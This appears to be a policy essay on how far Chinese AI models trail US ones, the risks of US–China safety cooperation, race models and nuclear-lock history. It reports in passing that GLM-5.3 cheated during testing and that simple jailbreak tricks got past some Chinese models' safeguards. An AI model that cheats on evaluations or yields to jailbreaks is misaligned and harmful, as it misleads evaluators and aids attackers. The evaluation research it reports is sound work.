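Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US models on this index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, and found an average lag of four months. This approximates the gap between Chinese and US models, because the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since 2024 as in the two years before, so a seven-month lag now represents a much larger difference in ability than it did in 2023.

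Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap widened again.

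These estimates differ too much for any test to show that a policy had shortened the United States' lead by three weeks. American officials therefore have to judge such a policy in advance, by working out what Chinese developers would learn or receive from it.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models so far at 2.8 trillion parameters, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), after Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. The test was run by Arena, a company that ranks models by asking people to choose between their answers. In Arena's general text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's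 flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

Moonshot's own figures were less dramatic. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the company's published results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12.

A week after the announcement, the British and American governments published joint tests of the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never got the target to run code of the attacker's choosing, which is the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

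The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a way to break in.

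Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier in building websites but well short of it in breaking into networks, so "erased" was too strong, at least for the abilities that matter most to security officials. The governments did not estimate an overall lag in months, and their score for the model's general hacking ability was based only on the V8 test. The Decoder reported that US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained its model on the outputs of Anthropic's.

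A model that is well behind can still be dangerous. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of these attempted attacks, and a success rate of one in ten is enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

The best American models have also improved since July. AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planned way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models got through it every time they completed a run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on it.

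### Errors in both directions

Several things can make Chinese models look closer to American models than they are. Developers choose which results to publish, and they may have trained their models on questions from public benchmarks. A model can also cheat during testing. The security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing this, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). And CAISI's estimates compare only released models, so they leave out any that American laboratories haven't released.

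Other errors make Chinese models look further behind. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Scores also leave out price. A full run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

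Safeguards matter even more. The governments switched off many of the American models' protections to measure their full ability, but criminals normally face those protections. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop exploits. The weaker Chinese model may therefore be more useful to a criminal, so a six-month lead is little reassurance to a government worried about shared risks.

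### Compute, adoption and military use

The gap looks far wider in compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much compute but scored only about two points higher on Epoch AI's index (147.4 against 145.1), partly because Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later. OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 150.

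Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative". The figures also exclude compute used for experiments and for serving customers, so they are a poor guide to national totals. But the contrast is too large to be an estimating error. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls it somewhat baffling that American companies have such a large lead in resources and still can't pull away.

Compute may matter less than US policymakers think, or it may matter for things other than a single model's score, such as how many people can use the model and how many research ideas a laboratory can try at once. If the second explanation is right, a policy that gives China a lot of compute could strengthen its AI substantially even if the gap on tests hardly moves for a year.

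Evidence about adoption is patchier. NIST (2025) found that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, from a low base. Downloads are only a rough indication of use, and these were worldwide, so they reveal little about how far AI has changed Chinese factories or hospitals. Yet Beijing may care most about changes of that kind. Werbach notes that China's national plan for AI treats the technology as a way to develop the economy, and that the leading Chinese developers are less preoccupied than American ones with building a machine that matches humans at everything. China also has many capable developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. If that is right, Washington could hold back one company without slowing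 the spread of Chinese AI very much.

Military use is the hardest to measure because armed forces keep their best systems secret, and model tests are a weak substitute. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that assessments of cyber operations should cover the whole system, including the tools around the model and how much the model is allowed to do without human approval. Suspected Chinese operators had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells defence services and has a commercial interest in alarm, but its point about whole systems is sound. A military that has connected an older model to its networks may gain more from AI than one whose better model is still awaiting approval.

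### What a lead is worth

Treasury Secretary Bessent put the official American view bluntly in June 2026, when he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked this above safety and job losses.

The timing gives limited support to his claim that China talks about AI only because the United States is ahead. Beijing agreed to the incident channel two months after Kimi K3 appeared, when by most accounts the gap had narrowed. If China were negotiating only out of weakness, its interest should have been fading by then, although the United States was still ahead.

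Some argue that an AI lead matters militarily because better models find software flaws faster and help commanders decide sooner, so the leading country could threaten or deter the other. Sceptics reply that a lead of months is too short to use. Armed forces usually take years to buy a new system and learn to use it, by which time the rival has an equivalent. This objection is persuasive for aircraft and ships but weaker for hacking, where an agency can start using a new model almost immediately.

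Companies have already used a short lead for defence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable skills about five months later. AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

A lead could also give American laboratories time to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question for this purpose is how the gap would change if the Americans slowed down. It separates the abilities that China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or spying. Suppose China is six months behind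 and half of its progress depends on American progress. A six-month pause in the United States would then shrink the lead by about three months rather than six. Nobody knows the true share, but it affects how much time the lead could provide for safety work.

The possibility that AI will take over AI research raises the stakes most. If AI systems double in ability every seven months, a country seven months ahead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If automated researchers shorten the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its systems 128 times as capable (2⁷). Measuring the lead in months, the most common yardstick, would miss this change. This is the best argument for treating even small losses as serious, but it assumes that automation speeds up research that much and that limited compute and slow experiments don't hold it back. Epoch AI links the recent acceleration on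 its index to new training methods and models that reason at length, so that acceleration is not evidence that automation is speeding up research.

Chasing a lead can also make the race faster and less careful. Werbach argues that once winning matters most, concerns such as privacy and bias count only if they affect the result. The Trump administration did narrow the government's safety work, though it kept the parts on cybersecurity and on models that don't behave as intended. Pressure from a rival that is catching up has a similar effect. After Kimi K3, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American companies as under intensified pressure from China's advances. A company under that pressure has less reason to delay a release for more testing.

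China has its own reasons to object to an American lead. Its foreign ministry says the two leading AI powers should work together, and Xi has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, which sounds more like a long contest than a single victory. But Chinese officials also complain of American monopoly and hegemony. Bessent warned publicly in September that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory. If so, Beijing has every reason to think the same about an American victory and to spend more on preventing it. How threatening the lead looks to China will depend partly on what Americans do with it. Many of the flaws that defenders found with Mythos Preview were presumably in software that Chinese hospitals and banks also use, so repairing them made China safer too.

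## How can safety cooperation make a rival's AI stronger?

Most safety cooperation teaches Chinese AI developers something, and much AI safety research is dual-use, meaning that it makes AI safer but can also make it more capable. Repairing shared software is an exception because it makes China safer without teaching its AI developers anything.

Bucknall and colleagues name four dangers in technical cooperation between rivals. Joint research may advance AI capabilities worldwide, including harmful ones. It may help the rival catch up. It may expose secrets outside AI, since researchers studying how an AI model could attack a country's networks may need to know how those networks are built. And it may give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries then use.

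Safety cooperation directly shrinks the US lead in AI capability only if it helps China more than the United States. An advance that spreads worldwide improves both countries' models, so the lead stays roughly the same. It can still make Americans less safe if criminals download an open-weight model that has the new ability.

### How a safety technique makes a model more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the main ways to teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, which a newly trained model does badly even though it is good at continuing a text. Developers have the model write several answers to the same question and ask people which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the second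 one.

The same procedure also makes the model more useful, because people prefer answers that are clear and correct. It works for any values the raters hold, and RAND points out that it can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A Chinese company that got better at it could therefore build a chatbot that gives attackers less help, pleases customers more and departs less often from the party line. Developers in both countries have used the technique for years, so sharing the basic version would reveal little, but sharing refinements might reveal more.

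A test for dangerous skills can also be used to train a model in those skills. To measure hacking ability, testers need a set of tasks, a simulated computer to attack and a program that checks whether the attack worked. A developer with all three can have a model attempt each task many times and train it to repeat the attempts that the program marks as successful. If the British and American governments had given Moonshot the Chrome flaws and the checking program from their tests of Kimi K3, the company would have had exercises in the skill its model lacked.

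Interpretability research can help a rival in a less predictable way. Researchers study the inside of a model to learn how it produces its answers, mainly so that developers can show that it is safe. Suppose they discover that one group of components only finds an earlier use of a phrase and copies what came after it. An engineer can then look for a component that does the same job with less computation. RAND reports that such discoveries have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. The resulting models are no safer, but they need less computing power. That matters most to developers who can't buy enough chips, so American chip controls make these discoveries more valuable to Chinese developers than to American ones.

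*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety tests with their general ability and found that about half of the tests largely tracked that ability. Tests for truthfulness and for resistance to a fixed set of hostile inputs were among them. Tests for bias and for resistance to attackers who adapt to the model tracked general ability much less. On tests of weapons-related risk, more capable models did worse.

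These correlations may help American negotiators decide which subjects to prioritize, though they don't prove that research on truthfulness makes a model more capable. Chinese models will probably score better on truthfulness as they improve, even without American help. Their knowledge of weapons will probably also make them more dangerous as they catch up, unless somebody works specifically on preventing that.

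Many scientists think the worry about helping rivals is overdone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) argues that sharing much of what safety researchers learn, except sensitive intellectual property, serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". Its more than 100 contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei. The claim is easy to believe for some of the priorities listed, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or removing abusive images from training data, but harder to believe for tougher tests of hacking ability, which are also on the list.

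### Which research areas are safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research against the four dangers they identified. They judged verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification research develops ways to check claims, such as how much compute a training run used. Knowing how to check this figure doesn't help anyone build a better model. The main danger is exposing other secrets. Designing a check that runs on the chips themselves could require detailed knowledge of the chips, and an inspector who counts processors in a data centre may also notice how the building is guarded. A dishonest partner might also plant a flaw in the checking method so that it can cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying people to find flaws. Their main exception is formal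 verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets a specification, because the proof might reveal properties of the system that its developers didn't know about.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as what a company should do before releasing a model or what counts as an AI incident. The parties write down what they all already know, without needing access to each other's models. The danger is mostly political, because governments and companies try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations promoted and that China then applied to foreign companies, though they consider such misuse exceptional. Sharing too much detail is also a risk. Two countries can agree on a general standard for protecting model weights from theft, but if they compare their actual defences,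 each learns where the other is weak.

Infrastructure covers the computers and software that safety researchers use. A program for running tests gives away very little, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes one called Inspect. A jointly owned computing cluster is riskier, because a machine that can run large safety experiments can also train models. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would find it hard to gain a big advantage secretly on a system that its partners can watch. But China has much less compute than the United States, so even open use of a shared cluster might help China more.

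Evaluations carry the most direct risk of helping a rival catch up, because the prompting methods that testers use can improve a model's performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the phrase into their products. A numerical score for a dangerous skill also helps a developer trying to build that skill, because it shows whether a change to the model worked. Joint testing requires privileged access, which creates opportunities to do harm. Tests for bias or false statements raise few of these problems.

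This ranking reflects expert judgement, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating in each area. The safest subjects to share may also do the least good. A method for confirming how much compute a company used won't stop its model from helping to make a pathogen, but a good test of the model's biological capabilities might. So the ranking is not an argument against sharing tests, and Bucknall and colleagues don't use it as one.

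### What a warning gives away

Even a warning without technical details can help a rival, because it shows that something is possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous ability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning lets defenders prepare, but a competitor that hears it may speed up its own research, because it knows that dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects.

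Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival takes this into account. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find such a danger are far advanced, and that these warn 40% of the time while the others warn 80% of the time. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is then

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

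The rival speeds up only if this figure is high enough to justify the cost and the added risk of an accident. Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident, provided the laboratory gains nothing else from giving them. Since an accident would hurt the laboratory too, it warns only when it expects defenders to lower the risk by more than the rival raises it. A subsidy gives laboratories another reason to warn, so they may do so even when they expect the overall risk to rise.

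There is some evidence that companies react this way. Ding notes that OpenAI began a project on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release plans.

In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes a rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not protect in the same way, because the rival would receive the warnings even though the public would not. If American officials warned Beijing that a new model could break into a certain kind of system, they would also reveal that an American laboratory had built such a model. A message that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking a server in Shanghai would reveal much less, and Chinese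 engineers could act on it at once.

Former American officials expect safety talks to also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese suspicion of American motives makes this prospect less attractive to Beijing. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has voiced that suspicion about the safety talks. A Chinese official who hands over a list of recent AI failures has good reason to wonder whether the United States will use it to fix its own models or to choose targets.

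### Safer systems in riskier places

Safety research can also strengthen a rival without improving its models' scores. Companies and armies avoid using AI where they don't trust it, so they will use a more dependable system more widely. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes that could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". Bengio and colleagues also say worries about reliability and security are leading obstacles to adopting AI agents. They consider this good news, but it is hard to reconcile with their view that sharing has almost no downside.

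A Chinese electricity company might refuse to let an AI agent run its network because the agent makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 100. If an American technique cut this to one in 10,000, the company might connect the agent and let it make 1,000 decisions a day. The agent would be 100 times less likely to make a serious mistake in each decision, but the network would suffer one about every ten days, when before it had suffered none. China's economy would probably gain from the automation too, though comparing AI test scores would hardly show it.

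RAND sees three dangers for the United States if China uses AI more widely. China becomes a stronger competitor, its military may adopt systems that are safer than before but still unreliable enough to start a crisis, and the effects of large accidents may spread beyond its borders.

People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually remain worthwhile because the extra risk cancels only part of the benefit. Competition can make the effect stronger, and Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model of the safety-performance trade-off (SPT) to show how. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. In it, each developer can choose between a cautious system and a more powerful one that is more likely to beat the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster.

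A small safety improvement can increase the risk of disaster if it leads a developer to release a more ambitious system. In an example with invented numbers, a developer can release a modest system with a 2% chance of disaster or an ambitious one with a 10% chance, and it chooses the modest one because 10% is too much. Then a safety technique reduces the ambitious system's risk to 5%. The developer finds this acceptable and switches, so the actual risk rises from 2% to 5%. If the technique had reduced the ambitious system's risk to 1%, the developer would still have switched, but the actual risk would have fallen from 2% to 1%.

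Modeling Cooperation thinks competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that a breakthrough would increase risk only under restrictive assumptions and is very unlikely to do so in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, treats an increase in risk as a more serious possibility. In its model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work if the states are not yet using the riskiest versions.

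In both models, safety help does the most good when the recipient is already taking all the risks it can. Such a developer has no more powerful system in reserve, so it can't respond to the help by becoming more reckless. A company that releases its best model with weak safeguards roughly fits this description, and several Chinese developers came close to it in the summer of 2026. An army that has kept AI away from its weapons because it doesn't trust the technology does not fit. Helping Chinese companies stop their chatbots from assisting terrorists would therefore be less risky for Washington than helping the People's Liberation Army make its drones reliable.

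### What the race models predict

Cooperation can change how hard the two countries race as well as what each knows. In the best-known model of this, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

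In the model, the number *e*, called enmity, measures how hostile the teams are to each other. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, and one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

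*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the calculated safety level is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams that are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), it is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two fully hostile teams know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This seems to count against exchanging test results, but talks that reveal abilities might also reduce hostility. If the teams know everything about each other and *e* is 0.5, the formula gives a 42% chance of disaster, which is lower than the 50% for fully hostile teams that know nothing. So whether an exchange makes the race safer depends partly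 on whether the two countries trust each other more afterwards.

Later work has qualified the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states that learn about each other's abilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may drop their precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are less risky when everyone's abilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless even a small lead is nearly certain to win. They note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Some American fears about Chinese AI may rest on such overestimates, and better information would calm them.

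Models differ on whether the world becomes more dangerous when a rival catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the answer depends on how hostile the rival is. A state that is behind but only moderately hostile waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, so helping it raises the danger. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind risks using unsafe technology to get ahead, so the danger falls if it catches up. In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This is only modest evidence that catching up can make a state less reckless, because the players were not running governments. But a small gain for China might make Beijing a little less reckless, and Washington should not count every such gain as a pure loss.

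Some papers go further and recommend strengthening the rival on purpose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the weaker state gives up the most dangerous research. The weaker state keeps its ability to rejoin the race, so the leader has a reason to honour the deal. If the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only when the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

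Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead by rushing. Under assumptions taken partly from a pessimistic scenario, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous phase of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Coordinating their pace would extend this phase to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The starting figures are assumptions, so only the comparison is informative. Full openness would eliminate the United States' lead over China, and Gan acknowledges that published findings reach foreign rivals.

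Each of these models leaves out something that matters here. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, assume a single race with one winner, but American and Chinese companies release new AI systems every few months. The models are more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for predicting its result.

### A worked example

A cost-benefit calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter most. All the figures below are illustrative.

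Suppose cooperation on testing would reduce the chance of a serious AI incident from 4% to 3%, and that the incident would do $1 trillion of damage, half of it to the United States. The expected American gain is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Suppose the cooperation also shortens the American lead over China by 0.1 month, about three days. If Washington values each month of lead at $20 billion, it loses $2 billion, leaving a net gain of $3 billion.

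If more organisations adopt Chinese systems because they are more dependable, and this wider use raises the remaining risk by a fifth, from 3% to 3.6%, the risk falls by only 0.4 points overall. That reduction is worth $2 billion to the United States, so the deal just breaks even.

| Increase in the remaining risk through wider use | Final risk | US safety gain | Cost of the shorter lead | Net result |
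|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | $5 billion | $2 billion | +$3 billion |
| A tenth | 3.3% | $3.5 billion | $2 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| A fifth | 3.6% | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| A third | 4.0% | 0 | $2 billion | −$2 billion |

A change in the price of the lead can have as large an effect. Even without wider use, the deal only breaks even if a month of lead is worth $50 billion. So where might a price of $20 billion come from? The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers one way to think about it. If neither country is racing, the chance *P* that the leader wins is

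*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of the lead, σ measures how uncertain the technology is, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Suppose both Δ and σ are six months. The United States then has a 73% chance of winning, and losing 0.1 month reduces this by about a third of a percentage point. For that loss to cost $2 billion, winning must be worth about $600 billion. An official who expects the winner to dominate the century would put the figure far higher and reject the deal. One who thinks that AI leadership will keep changing hands would put it lower.

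Wider use makes China's economy and perhaps its army stronger, an important drawback that the example's price per month of lead doesn't cover. The example also assumes that the damage would stop at $1 trillion. That is far too low for a pandemic, and a larger figure would favour cooperation.

### Would Chinese researchers find the same techniques anyway?

If China's highly skilled AI researchers will eventually discover most of what Americans know, then American secrecy only delays them, and the US loses little by sharing what it knows. There is good evidence for that premise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for severe risks had moved closer to American and British methods. Chinese models also trail the best American ones by months rather than years.

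RAND accepts that the argument is partly true but replies that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. Sharing a technique that China would have found in six months gives China six extra months to use it, and those months would matter far more if AI took over AI research.

RAND does not mention a weakness in this argument. If Chinese researchers would soon have found a technique themselves, they would soon have had its safety benefits too, so sharing it brings a smaller benefit as well as a smaller cost. In the worked example, if China would have discovered everything halfway through the period, and wider use is left out, the safety gain falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion and the cost from $2 billion to $1 billion. The deal is still worth making, but its net benefit falls from $3 billion to $1.5 billion.

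The case for sharing a safety technique is strongest when Chinese companies will develop its commercial use anyway but might neglect its safety use. Sharing it then does little to strengthen China's AI and still brings most of the safety benefit. Biological testing may be an example. Companies have good reason to find better ways of prompting their models, since customers benefit, but much less reason to spend money finding out whether a model could help a terrorist. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. If they already know how to run such tests, teaching them the technique will change little, and Washington would do better to ask them to commit to running the tests.

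RAND therefore recommends that the United States concentrate on non-technical subjects. These include procedures for managing risk, "red lines" that mark when a model's abilities should cause alarm, commitments to take specific precautions if a model acquires specific abilities, and how to run a government testing institute. The history of nuclear locks suggests that experts who have met over such subjects would also find it easier to work together on harder ones later.

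The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND made its recommendation in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how such a scheme should work. The incident channel, as Lim and Kok (2026) describe it in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, is close to what RAND recommended.

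Non-technical cooperation still carries some risk. RAND concedes that better risk management could also encourage Chinese organisations to use AI more widely. Limiting cooperation to non-technical subjects would also exclude verification research, which is highly technical but which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safest subjects to share. A better rule might be to ask whether the Chinese side would learn anything about building or prompting a model. By that standard, a method for checking how much compute a company has used is acceptable, even though engineers must design it.

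Such modest cooperation probably has modest benefits too. If the incident channel reduced the chance of the trillion-dollar incident only from 4% to 3.9%, it would be worth $500 million to the United States. If each month of American lead is worth $20 billion, the channel would pay for itself as long as it shortened that lead by less than about 18 hours.

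## What happened when rivals shared safety technology before?

American governments have had to decide several times whether to help a nuclear rival avoid accidents. In the 1960s they told the Soviet Union about coded locks for warheads, but they later refused China and Pakistan the same help. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese ones on guarding nuclear material, until an espionage scandal ended the exchange. Washington and Moscow also agreed on a hotline and on rules for warships without giving away secret technology.

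### Coded locks for the Soviet Union

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. The idea grew out of American worries around 1960 about bases in Europe where a few US soldiers guarded American bombs on allied aircraft. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962. Early versions were little more than combination locks. Later ones shut down after too many wrong guesses, and engineers built them deep into the weapon so that a thief could not easily bypass them.

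A lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't increase its range or explosive power. A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war as easily as a rogue American one, so US officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied the episode in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), writes that it shared general concepts rather than designs. Neither account describes a transfer of hardware. A rival can learn from a concept that such a lock is possible and worth having, but a design also saves the rival's engineers some work. Early locks were so simple that explaining them revealed little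 about the warheads they protected.

The Soviet Union later built its own technical controls. It is hard to say how much the American hint contributed, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep their generals from firing nuclear weapons without permission. The absence of an unauthorised launch since then does not prove much, because there had been none before the locks either.

In Ding's explanation, whether states share safety technology depends partly on how complex it is. A government can describe a simple device in a speech, but sharing a complicated one requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, because much of what they know is practical skill that nobody has written down. Such close work can expose secrets about the weapon. Governments are more willing to accept this risk if their experts already know and trust the other side's. American and Soviet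 scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers since 1957. In the 1990s, when Russian and American laboratories worked together on much harder problems, they could build on decades of arms-control talks.

### Why China and Pakistan were refused

In 1982, Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He went as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and Agnew took the request to Washington. The Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives this account from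 the American side. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997.

The legal objection was weaker for China. The treaty forbids helping a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested its first weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. By 1994 Hecker's laboratory suspected that China had obtained help with locks from Russia. If so, the American refusal only delayed China's access to them.

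The treaty was a more serious obstacle with Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for training and equipment to guard Pakistan's arsenal but did not share its coded locks. According to RAND, American officials also feared that if Pakistan's government had firmer control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to launch, raising the overall danger. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. They later said that Pakistan had developed its own locks.

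RAND, like Ding, attributes much of the difference to earlier contact between experts, which the Americans had with the Soviet Union but lacked with China and Pakistan. But according to Hecker's history, Chinese physicists toured Los Alamos in 1978, and by 1994 weapons scientists from the United States and China had been visiting each other for years. The scientists got on well and wanted to do more, but officials in Washington had the final say, and they were mostly worried about espionage and China's dealings with Pakistan. Contact between scientists may be necessary for this kind of cooperation, but in China's case it was not enough.

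### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

In 1994 Hecker's team concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through strict procedures, because the designs offered little protection. The warheads appeared to lack "one-point safety", a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally detonates at any single point. Hecker and the Chinese scientists were both interested in working on such problems.

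The State Department approved much narrower discussions between American and Chinese laboratories, covering how to guard and account for nuclear material, how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and, later, how to control exports. The Americans had no authority to discuss warhead safety, which had prompted much of Hecker's concern.

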